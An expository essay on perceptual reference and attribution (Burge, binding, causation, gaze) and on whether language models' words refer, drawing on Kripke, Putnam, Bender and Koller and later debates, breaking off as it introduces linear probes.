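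Someone can see the chameleon while getting most of its features wrong, for example by taking it for a blue leaf. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, Burge holds that the right causal link to the animal is not enough for reference, so at least one attribution must be correct. That attribution may be very general, such as that the thing is a connected body one could follow as it moves.

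Schwarz objects that Burge merely stipulates that perception refers to particular things. Tracking experiments provide some evidence that it does. Researchers show people eight moving items, for example, and flash four of them to mark the ones to follow. People can usually follow about four, but they often miss changes in the colour or shape of those items. This suggests that some part of the visual state stays with the item while the features attached to it change or disappear. It doesn't quite settle the case of Fred, since a description such as "the one that was just there" could also keep picking out the same item as it moves.

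Quilty-Dunn and Green use such experiments to argue against Burge's claim that attribution always supports reference. If it did, they argue, the visual system should use every feature it attributes to a thing to determine whether it is the same thing as before. It sometimes uses colour. In one experiment, people moved their eyes towards one of several coloured discs in a ring. During the movement, when people see very little, the ring sometimes turned slightly, so that their gaze landed halfway between that disc and its neighbour. Their first corrective eye movement went to the disc of the original colour on 98 per cent of trials. In other displays, the visual system does not use such features. For example, when a square and a circle below it both disappear, and a circle with a square below it appears slightly to one side, people see two things move sideways and change shape, although they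 could have seen two things keep their shapes and swap places.

The features that guide reference therefore vary with the situation, and Quilty-Dunn and Green conclude that some perceptual attributions may be claims in their own right, like "is green" in the sentence. Burge could reply that colour and shape help vision pick a thing out initially, even when they don't help vision follow it. But he would have to show that they always do, because a single attributed feature that never guides reference would refute the general claim.

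### Constancy

An object's image on the retina is a poor guide to its size and shape. A small plate nearby and a larger one further away can cast the same image, and a round plate casts an oval image when it is tilted. Yet people usually see the tilted plate as round, an ability called perceptual constancy. A state that merely registered the pattern of light would change whenever the plate tilted, but the state that represents the plate as round stays the same, which is a reason to think that it attributes a shape to the plate and not to the image. Burge holds that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

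Constancy helps explain how a state in the frog's brain could be about anything further away than the retina, a problem that troubled theories of content. It does not settle whether the state is about food or something small and dark, since both are out in the world. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also raises the worry that Burge's arguments rely too heavily on vision. It is harder to say what would stay constant in a smell than what stays constant when a plate tilts.

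### Binding

Suppose a display contains a red square and a blue circle. If the visual system registers only that red, blue, a square and a circle are present, it will register the same thing when the square is blue and the circle is red. To see either display correctly, it has to represent which colour belongs to which shape, and the problem of how it does this is called the *binding problem*.

The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that the brain analyses colour and shape separately and uses location to put them back together. Attention moves over the scene like a spotlight and joins the features at each location. If so, people attending to something else should sometimes join features wrongly and see what Treisman called *illusory conjunctions*.

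She and Hilary Schmidt tested this in a study published in 1982. They briefly showed people a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. The participants had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on any single letter. On about a third of trials, they reported a letter in another letter's colour. Some of these errors could have come from misperceiving a colour rather than joining two features wrongly, so Treisman and Schmidt subtracted the rate at which people reported features that weren't in the display. That left illusory conjunctions on about a quarter of trials. About half the participants also said they had seen coloured digits, although the experimenters had told them the digits would always be black.

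*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes another experiment by the pair, a search task. If people were looking for a red N, the display might contain a green N, a red X and a blue S. They wrongly said that the target was there on 35 per cent of such trials. When the X was brown, so that there was no red to combine with the shape of the N, the figure fell to 22 per cent.

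Prinzmetal's own experiment suggests that location is only part of the explanation. Twelve people looked for a plus sign among two rows of circles. On some trials there was no plus, only a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another. People reported a plus on 22 per cent of these trials when the two lines were in the same row, but on 15 per cent when the lines were equally far apart in different rows. People seem to join features more readily when they see them as belonging to one group or object.

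Later work casts doubt on Treisman's explanation of the errors. *Illusory conjunctions* (Navon and Ehrlich, 1995) points out that the conditions in the 1982 study differed in more than attention, such as in how long the display lasted and how soon people reported what they saw. In *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (2020), Henderson and McClelland failed to produce illusory conjunctions in several of their first experiments. They attribute most published cases to *crowding*, in which things close together at the edge of vision interfere with one another. Crowding causes such errors even when people have 15 seconds to look. The remaining errors, between letters far apart, depended mainly on whether the letter people had to report was just inside a nearby digit, and hardly at all on where the other letter was. A spotlight of attention wide enough to cover both letters does not easily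 explain this pattern. They suggest instead that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" in which people process a letter poorly, so that colour from elsewhere can intrude.

Whatever causes the errors, they show that someone can detect every feature in a scene and still attribute one to the wrong thing.

### Binding by multiplication

When a language model reads that the square is red and the circle is blue, it must track which color belongs to which shape, as the eye must. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a general solution to this problem for neural networks, which represent things by *vectors*, or lists of numbers.

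Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 1) and circle (1, −1). If a network adds the vectors for everything in a scene, the two scenes get the same sum, because they contain the same four vectors. Before adding, Smolensky's method multiplies each colour by the shape it belongs to, using the *outer product*, or tensor product. The outer product of two vectors is a grid containing each number in the first multiplied by each number in the second. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

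| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the four vectors | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Colour of the square × square | 1, 1 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, 1 |
| Colour of the circle × circle | 0, 0 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 0, 0 |
| Sum of the two grids | 1, 1 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 1, 1 |

The last row differs between the scenes, and we can calculate the colours from it. We find the colour of the square by multiplying each row of the grid by the vector for square, number by number, and adding up the products in each row. In the first scene, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The result, (2, 0), is twice the vector for red, so the square is red. In the second scene, the same calculation gives (0, 2), so the square is blue.

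In Smolensky's terms, the shapes are *roles* and the colours are the *fillers* that occupy them. The circle does not disturb the answer about the square because the two shape vectors are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) shows that any number of pairs can share a grid without interference if their roles are orthogonal. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a slightly more complicated calculation is exact under the weaker condition that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and often works well even when that condition is not met. The same method can distinguish ¾ from 4/3 by binding 3 to the numerator role in one case and the denominator role in the other. A role can itself be the product of an earlier binding, as in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), so the method can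 also represent nested structures.

The disadvantage is that the representation grows with each binding. If each vector has 100 numbers, binding a colour to a shape produces 10,000 numbers, and binding the result to a third vector produces a million.

Using shapes as roles also fails if the scene contains two squares, one red and one blue. The calculation then gives (2, 2), a mixture of both colours. We can fix this by giving each *thing* its own role vector and binding its colour and shape to that vector. This brings back the distinction between reference and attribution, because the role vector stands for the thing and the fillers stand for its features. But the arithmetic does not determine which thing in the world a role vector stands for. That needs some further connection, such as the visual tracking of a moving object. The arithmetic also shows only that a network could bind features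 in this way, not that brains do.

### Sentences and maps

Sentences and maps attribute features to things in different ways. In "Bob loves Mary", word order determines who loves whom. On a map, a marker's position determines which place it applies to. Some philosophers, including Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, treat a map's markers as predicates, so that a blue patch applies "is water" to a place much as a sentence would.

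Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argues that maps and sentences differ in a basic way. A sentence can combine almost any subject with almost any predicate, because predication adds very little beyond applying the property to the object. A marker on a map always means that something is at that location. A map can place a woman in a red shirt beside the post office, but it cannot represent that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without placing those people somewhere. Camp compares maps to family trees, in which a shared branching point always means common ancestry. It is simpler to say that the structure of a family tree has a fixed meaning than to say that it has the structure of a sentence and people just happen to use it for one topic.

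Maps and sentences also differ in what they imply by leaving something out. A navigation map that marks some places as mountainous represents unmarked places as not mountainous, but the sentence "Snowdon is high" implies nothing about the height of other hills. Camp thinks this contrast is weaker than others take it to be. If you sketch the way to a party and mark a petrol station just before a turning, nobody concludes that the route has no other petrol stations.

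Despite these limits, a map can direct as well as describe. Camp imagines drawing the estate she would build if she won the lottery. The drawing shows where the pond and gardens would go but specifies no scale or site, and she could hand it to an architect as an order. The example also counts against treating places on a map as names, because any suitable piece of land would satisfy the drawing.

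In Treisman's account, vision groups features by their place, as a map does. Burge (2022), in *Perception*, also gives perception an *iconic* format, closer to a picture than to a sentence. But places alone cannot explain how people see moving things. In another experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Green discuss, letters appear on several objects and vanish, and the objects then move. People respond faster to a letter that reappears on the object that carried it before, even though that object has moved. The visual system has attached the letter to the object and not just to the place, whereas a map with fixed markers attaches features only to places.

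### Do people see causation?

Colour, shape and position are fairly simple features. Burge thinks perception attributes only a small number of features, and that representing something *as* a piano or a teacup requires capacities beyond the perceptual system. Other philosophers and psychologists think people can see much more complex features, and the best experimental evidence is for causation.

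*Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, a recent replication, describes a display that the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte used to study how people perceive causality. A black square moves steadily towards a stationary red one and stops when they touch, and the red square immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. Observers see the black square bump into the red one and make it go, rather than just two movements. Michotte called this the *launching effect*.

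Perhaps people see only the movements and judge that one caused the other. In 2013 Martin Rolfs and colleagues tested this with *adaptation*, the process that makes a still rock seem to drift upwards after you stare at a waterfall. They showed people many launching events, then ambiguous events in which one disc could seem either to hit another or to pass over it. After the launches, people were less likely to see the ambiguous events as collisions. *The Language of Vision* stresses that this happened only when the ambiguous events fell on the same part of the retina as the launches. Adapting to the left and right of where someone was looking had no effect above and below it, and when the eyes moved, the affected area moved with them. If people had just become more reluctant to *judge* events to be collisions, the effect should have appeared everywhere.

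*Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction* adds that adaptation depends on the direction of the launch but works across a range of speeds. The researchers also used "slip" events, which matched the launches in features such as speed and time of contact but did not look causal. The slips had no comparable effect, so adaptation to movement alone does not explain the result.

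Someone who thinks that judgement, rather than vision, attributes causation can still accept all of this. The visual system may detect a pattern in which one thing stops at the edge of another just as the other starts to move. Adaptation would weaken the response to that pattern, and a later judgement would interpret the pattern as causation. The experiments show that vision responds to launches in a special way, but not whether it attributes causation or only the pattern that usually goes with it. The dispute resembles the one about the frog and the pellet. Nothing on the screen pushes anything, so if vision attributes causation, everyone who watches Michotte's squares misperceives them, whereas if it attributes only the pattern, they see the squares correctly and any mistake is in what they conclude.

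Burge's test does not easily decide the matter either. An effect tied to one part of the retina need not mean that the mechanism represents the image rather than the world. Colour adaptation is also tied to the retina, yet people see the colours of things. A better test would be whether people still see a launch as the same kind of event when they view it from different angles, as they still see a tilted plate as round.

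### A beam from the eyes

The brain may also attribute a feature that nothing has. In 2019 Arvid Guterstam, Michael Graziano and colleagues showed people a picture of a face looking at a paper tube from one side, and asked how far the tube could tilt before it fell over. People judged that it could tilt further towards the face than away from it, as if the gaze were gently pushing it. When the face wore a blindfold, the difference disappeared. Few participants believed that anything comes out of people's eyes, so the researchers concluded that the brain has an implicit model of gaze as a beam that carries force.

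Other experiments look for traces of this model in the perception of motion. After watching something move in one direction, people are slower and less accurate at recognising motion in that direction. *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze* reports a similar effect after people view still pictures of someone looking at an object, as though something had been moving from the eyes to the object. According to *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze*, the effect is confined to the line of sight. One would expect this of a beam, and it is harder to explain as a general sense that the picture points one way.

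*The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* explains the tube experiment differently, proposing that people perceive objects partly through the actions those objects make possible. It notes that variations on the experiment could help to separate the two explanations, because a beam should always push. If gaze sometimes seemed to pull the tube, that would count against the beam explanation.

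Graziano uses such findings to support his *attention schema theory* of awareness. Attention is a complicated process in which some signals in the brain win out over others, but the brain needs only a rough model to predict and control it. On Graziano's theory, this model leaves out the neurons and represents attention as an invisible substance by which a mind takes hold of an object. When people say that they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what the model contains. The brain uses a similar model for other people's attention, and the beam from the eyes is part of it. Though inaccurate, the model is useful because it keeps track of who is attending to what.

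Many philosophers object that this explains why people *believe* they have experiences without explaining why there is something it is like to see red or feel pain. A machine could contain a crude model of its own attention, and report that it is aware on that basis, without experiencing anything. Graziano replies that the belief is all there is to explain, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks their own experience is more certain than any theory of it. The gaze experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because they concern how people represent other people's attention.

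The two sides also disagree about what "awareness" refers to. Graziano thinks it refers to attention, and that people attribute features to attention that it does not have, as one might mistakenly see a chameleon as blue. His critics think it refers to experience itself, which a model of attention might leave out altogether.

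## How does a name refer, and do a language model's words refer?

Graziano's account of awareness assumes that people can refer to a thing while being badly wrong about it. Philosophers have studied how this is possible mainly by looking at proper names, and their answers are now relevant to the text that language models write. Suppose a model writes that the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this, so the sentence seems to be a false claim about Peano, though it may be only a string of letters that looks like one.

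### Names and descriptions

According to the *description theory*, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, people associate a description with a name, and the name refers to whatever fits the description. The University of Notre Dame's *Kripke's attack on descriptivism* says a strength of the theory is that it can explain how people use the name "Hesperus" for a planet that many of them have never seen and know hardly anything about. Frege distinguished a name's reference, the object itself, from its sense, which the philosopher Michael Dummett described as a means of determining the reference. "Morning star" and "evening star", an example repeated in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), both refer to Venus but differ in sense, so someone can understand both without knowing that they name the same planet. Later versions of the theory, including Searle's, replaced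 the single description with a cluster of descriptions, so that the name refers to whatever fits most of them.

A language model can produce any number of descriptions to go with a name, but under the description theory this isn't enough for the name to refer, because the words in those descriptions need referents too. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) recall the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone who tries to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone and is led from one set of symbols to another. People can escape this circle by perceiving some of the things their words describe, but a model trained only on text cannot. Anyone who accepts the description theory therefore has a reason to doubt that such a model's words refer.

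### Kripke's arguments from ignorance and error

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argues that the description theory is wrong about most names. One problem is that people often know too little to describe the one person they are naming. Most people who have heard of Cicero think of him only as a famous Roman orator, and there were several of those. Someone who says that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" is still talking about Feynman, although that description fits thousands of others. Some people identify Einstein as the discoverer of relativity, and relativity as Einstein's theory. Their description is circular, yet they still refer to Einstein.

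People can refer to someone even when what they believe about him is false. Kripke imagines a speaker whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, in a scenario where a man called Schmidt did the proof and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. According to the description theory, the speaker is referring to Schmidt when he says "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", and the sentence is true. Kripke thinks the speaker is obviously referring to Gödel and is mistaken about him. In a real case, many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers, which Richard Dedekind had found first, but they are not referring to Dedekind when they say "Peano".

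A defender could change the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". But someone who learned the old story about Peano would still refer to Peano even if most people had since learned to credit Dedekind. The new description is also circular if everyone relies on it, because people must already be able to refer to Gödel in order to attribute a proof to him.

Language models make mistakes of this kind. If a model's biography of Peano is so inaccurate that it fits Gödel better, the description theory implies that it is a fairly good biography of Gödel under the wrong name. Anyone checking the text would call it a bad biography of Peano, and that seems right. But for it to be right, the model's word "Peano" must be connected to Peano in some way that does not depend on what the model writes about him.

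### Chains of use

Kripke suggests that a name begins with a kind of baptism, in which someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Others then pick up the name and pass it on. A person who hears of Feynman in the marketplace can refer to him because a chain of such uses leads back to Feynman, even if he has forgotten where he heard the name. His beliefs about the chain do not matter either. If he learned "Cicero" from people talking about the orator but thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, he still refers to the orator.

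Not every causal chain from a name to a thing makes the name refer to that thing. If you hear of Napoleon and name your pet aardvark "Napoleon", a causal chain connects your use of the name to the emperor, but you are talking about the aardvark. Kripke adds that anyone who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. This condition is the main difficulty in showing that a language model's words refer. Kripke said he was offering a better picture of naming, not a complete theory.

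Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), extends the idea to words for kinds of thing. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rain consist of XYZ, a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew what these liquids were made of, so an Earthling and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Yet the Earthling's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on what is around its speakers.

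Putnam also admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms because some people in his community can tell the two trees apart. He calls this the *division of linguistic labor*. People who wear gold rings need the word "gold", but they can rely on others to test whether a ring is gold.

We can apply the Twin Earth case to language models by imagining that each planet trains one on its writings from before 1750. If the two sets of texts matched letter for letter, and the training was otherwise identical, the two models would have identical weights. But if their words refer at all, "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, and nobody could discover this difference by examining the models alone.

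The philosopher Gareth Evans raised a problem for Kripke's picture with the name "Madagascar", which originally referred to a part of the African mainland. *Proper name change* (1998) reports Evans's version of the story, in which Marco Polo applied the name to the island by mistake, thinking he was following local usage. A chain leads from our use of the name through Marco Polo's to the mainland, so Kripke's picture seems to imply that we still refer to the mainland when we say "Madagascar", which we clearly don't. (*Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive change to the sixteenth century, long after Marco Polo.) Evans held that a speaker usually refers to the dominant source of the information he connects with the name, which for us is the island. Michaelson (2022) defends a causal theory that allows for such changes, so the case need not refute causal theories in general.

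Marco Polo intended to use "Madagascar" as other people did, which is the intention Kripke requires, but the name's reference eventually changed anyway. A language model could start a similar change, whether or not it had ever intended anything. If it regularly gave a village's name to the wrong village and enough people learned the name from it, the name would come to refer to that village.

### The octopus

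In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Bender and Koller make the best-known argument that language models don't grasp meaning. They distinguish the *form* of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from its *meaning*, which they define as a relation between forms and the communicative intentions people use them to convey. On their account, understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. They argue that a system trained only to predict forms has no way to learn this relation.

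In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one, because it has no idea what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but A accepts its reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to say. On this view, even its earlier replies made sense only because A gave them meaning.

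Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They predicted that any system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of this sort. That prediction now looks much weaker. Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person. The octopus was also a poor comparison in one respect, because it had read only two people's chat, whereas a modern model is trained on many descriptions of bears and sticks. But whether the word "bear" in a model's advice refers to bears depends more on the theory of reference than on how good the advice is.

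### Can a model inherit reference?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on Kripke and Putnam to answer the octopus argument. They compare two ways you might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, who has just read the sentence and knows nothing else about Peano, texts it to you. The ants have made no claim, but Luke has made a false one about Peano, even though he has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

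Now suppose that a language model's training text includes the sentence Luke read, and the model produces a similar one. The model has had no contact with Peano, but neither has Luke. The model also learned from words that already had a history of human use, not from bare forms. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a model belongs to the relevant community, though they do not claim to have shown that it does.

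Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say he can refer to Peano too. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. But Izzy is a person who presumably wants to get out, so the example doesn't show that something without wants or intentions could refer.

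Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two intentions that a speaker might need. The first is to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Luke's case shows that this is the wrong requirement, since his belief fits Gödel. The second is to use the name as the speaker's community does. This need not be a conscious thought, because small children use names successfully without thinking about communities. They leave open whether a language model can have even this minimal intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion does not follow from Kripke's theory, because Kripke thought that borrowing a reference requires a *deferential* intention of this kind.

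Ostertag (2025) makes the same objection in *Language Models and Externalism* and adds another. Mandelkern and Linzen explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ by pointing out that only H₂O appears in the history of our word. But oxygen appears in that history too, since every sample of water contains it, and "water" does not refer to oxygen. So a word's history cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. Appealing to experts does not help much, because even chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on what they are doing.

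The point about oxygen is correct, but it concerns how "water" got its reference, a question that would arise even without language models. However that happened, human speakers had connected the word to water long before anyone trained a model on it. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that reference depends only on history than against the claim that a later user of a word can inherit its reference. Ostertag accepts that models could in principle refer if they had the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but he doubts that either is the case.

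Other philosophers try to do without the intention. As Millière and Buckner describe their views, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to reproduce the patterns of earlier use, which keeps new uses consistent with old ones. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether, arguing that people can pass on a name by mechanical repetition. Koch's argument is attractive because Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark, where someone gives an existing name a new referent. A model trained to continue text as people would will normally use "Napoleon" for the emperor, and will use it for an aardvark only if the name has already been used that way in the conversation. If the intention matters only because it keeps uses consistent, the training is enough. Someone who thinks only agents can refer will not accept this,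 however reliable the training is.

Some philosophers agree that the chain exists but think an account of reference needs more. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appealing to history can make reference look too thin, as if it were only a line from a model's output through its training data to an object.

### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the assumption that words connect to things at all. On their *internalist* view, a word is more like an instruction to systems in a person's mind, and people understand one another because their minds work similarly enough. They repeat the philosopher Peter Strawson's point from the 1950s that "words do not refer; people do". Luke's message and the ants' trail consist of the same marks, but a reader treats them differently because she assumes that Luke meant something.

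They also argue that externalism covers only a narrow class of words, chiefly names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what a causal chain for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. Other words refer to different things depending on the speaker's situation. When a chatbot writes "here" or "us", there may be no particular place or group for the word to refer to.

However, Baggio and Murphy propose that a model's sentences are *about* whatever they would be about if people had written them. A model's summary of papers on electrons is about electrons, though the model does not refer to them. If "Peano taught in Bologna" meant nothing when a model wrote it, only a reader's interpretation could make it false, and they think it would be a mistake to make truth depend entirely on readers.

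For names, this proposal is close to what it is meant to replace. A fact-checker has to know which man the sentence about Bologna concerns. If it concerns Giuseppe Peano and is false because of where he taught, it is hard to see what saying that the name refers to Peano would add. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the *model* refers, and Mandelkern and Linzen set that question aside at the start to ask only about its words. The objection about "here" and "us" is stronger, because borrowing from other people's uses of those words could not supply a location.

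### Meaning without reference

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the octopus argument's assumption that there is no meaning without reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although there could be no such thing. A country could have postage stamps unlike the ones people picture, such as stamps made of clear glass or stamps that exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody learned the word by surveying all these possibilities. Roughly, something is a postage stamp if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, known as *conceptual role* theory, the meaning lies in how the concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery.

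Text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts relate to one another, because its writers used those concepts. Piantadosi and Hill cite work showing that a model trained only on text can recover much of how colours relate to one another. On their account, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people knew a good deal about what "water" meant before they knew water's chemical composition. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

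This is a plausible account of "postage stamp", but it cannot replace a theory of reference for names and kinds. In 1750, "water" had the same conceptual role on Earth and Twin Earth but referred to different liquids. Similarly, the theory can explain how a model might use "Peano" competently without explaining why the name refers to Peano. Millière and Buckner add that if a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, changing any belief could change every meaning. They also note that it is unclear whether learning which words tend to go together amounts to learning which inferences are correct.

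### Libraries and photocopiers

Even if a language model has no intentions, its words could refer the way words in a library book do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea, which they call *bibliotechnism*, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It also refers to him in printed copies of the book, and in a photocopy that a faulty machine makes by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference *basic* and the copies' reference *derivative*. Bibliotechnism holds that language models are tools for passing on text, like books and printing presses, so their words can refer only derivatively.

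The difficulty is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald start with a simpler program, which picks words at random from human texts and copies them out. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, as it would in a photocopy. But if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the words would not form a meaningful sentence, because only luck put them together. A second program copies the structure of a human sentence but replaces the name with one copied from elsewhere, and so prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful.

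A sentence can be grammatical without meaning anything, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose that a new sentence inherits meaning if the program that produced it reliably passes on the *intelligibility* of the text it learned from. Language models seem to do this, since almost everything they write is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. On this account, the sentence about Peano can have a meaning even if the model doesn't belong to a community or intend anything.

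### Names that a model invents

Copying cannot explain a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, though probably no text in the training data uses it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a harder test, which they did not run, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that the things named are new too. Models now do something similar whenever they write a program and name its parts.

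To save bibliotechnism, one would have to find human intentions somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might have supplied them, but models without such training also seem to write meaningful text.
- The model's makers might have intended its words to refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to indicate temperatures nobody has thought of. But then the same model would mean something if one team built it as a chatbot, and nothing if another built it only to measure the probability of sentences.
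- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to produce the request.
- The reader might supply the reference in understanding the text.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) makes the last suggestion. Cappelen and Dever agree with Kripke that a chain of communication outside the speaker determines what words are about, but think the usual accounts of it are too closely tied to human speakers to apply to AI. In their version, how an audience would understand a word can help to determine what it means. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four suggestions, but object that readers could equally well understand letters blown into the sand by the wind, even though such letters mean nothing. *What do Large Language Models Represent?* (Ruyant,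 2025) also gives the reader a central role, arguing that to converse with a chatbot is to engage in a fiction. Baggio and Murphy draw a contrast that raises one difficulty for this view. We judge what a character in a science fiction novel claims about electrons by the rules of the novel, but we judge a chatbot's summary of physics papers by how real electrons behave.

The new name might instead get its reference from a description. Kripke allowed that some names begin this way, such as "Jack the Ripper", which the police used for whoever had committed certain murders. "Marion Starlight" could refer to whoever fits the model's text, and the words in that text could have inherited their reference in the ordinary way. This would explain how many invented names refer without appealing to intentions. It works less well here, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also served on the Committee of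 Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something other than those facts must determine that.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that an invented name might refer because the model intends it to. According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight, and is much simpler than a description of the model's calculations. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore take invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. Millière and Buckner mention Pepp's more modest proposal that a model needs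 only a basic ability to have an object in mind.

The argument depends heavily on interpretationism, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that intentions require consciousness or a particular inner organisation. But the Starlight case suggests a test. If the model consistently names Robespierre when asked to reveal the answer, and rejects Saint-Just, that is evidence that the name already referred to Robespierre. If its answer changes from one attempt to the next, the name probably never referred to either man.

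### Images, action and the present state of the dispute

Researchers remain divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Philosophers still give opposite answers, as the titles of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) show. Millière and Buckner say that the debate depends on what people already assume about how words get their meaning. On a causal theory that does not require intentions, there is a strong case that ordinary names such as "Peano" refer when a model uses them. If intentions are necessary, the answer depends on what goes on inside the model.

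Cameras and robot bodies provide the contact with things that the octopus lacked, and a model trained on labelled pictures can recognise a coconut. But an inherited word does not get its reference from this ability, since Putnam's "elm" refers to elms although he cannot recognise one. The ability does make the model's grasp of the word richer, as Piantadosi and Hill would expect. They cite studies in which models trained on more than text match human judgements better.

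Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, go further and argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to connect with the world. Their account resembles the theories on which the frog's signal is about whatever its function is to track. A model that takes in pictures may represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that sends commands to a robot does not connect with the world just because another part of the machine moves. That connection depends on whether training has selected the model's inner states for carrying information about the world that guides successful behaviour. According to Millière and Buckner, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human preferences can do this, because it rewards more than predicting text. Lederman and Mahowald's point about models without such training is a problem for this account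 only if the account is meant to explain how the words a model prints refer. A printed "Peano" could refer by inheritance even if no inner state of the model were about him.

A body may still help with the words that Baggio and Murphy thought hardest for a chatbot, such as "here". In English, "here" normally refers to the speaker's location. If a robot under a sink says "The leak is here", it has a definite location where a plumber can look for the leak.

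## What do the inner states of a neural network represent?

What a language model's inner states are about is a separate question from what its words refer to. To find out, researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them and run the network again on the same input, which Lettvin could not do with his frogs.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to identify a feature from a network's activations. To look for a representation of tense, for example, they run a model on many sentences, record its activations and train the probe to tell past from present using only those activations. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With two activations and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the activations (3, 4) score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while (4, −3) scores 0. The weights define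 a *direction* in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

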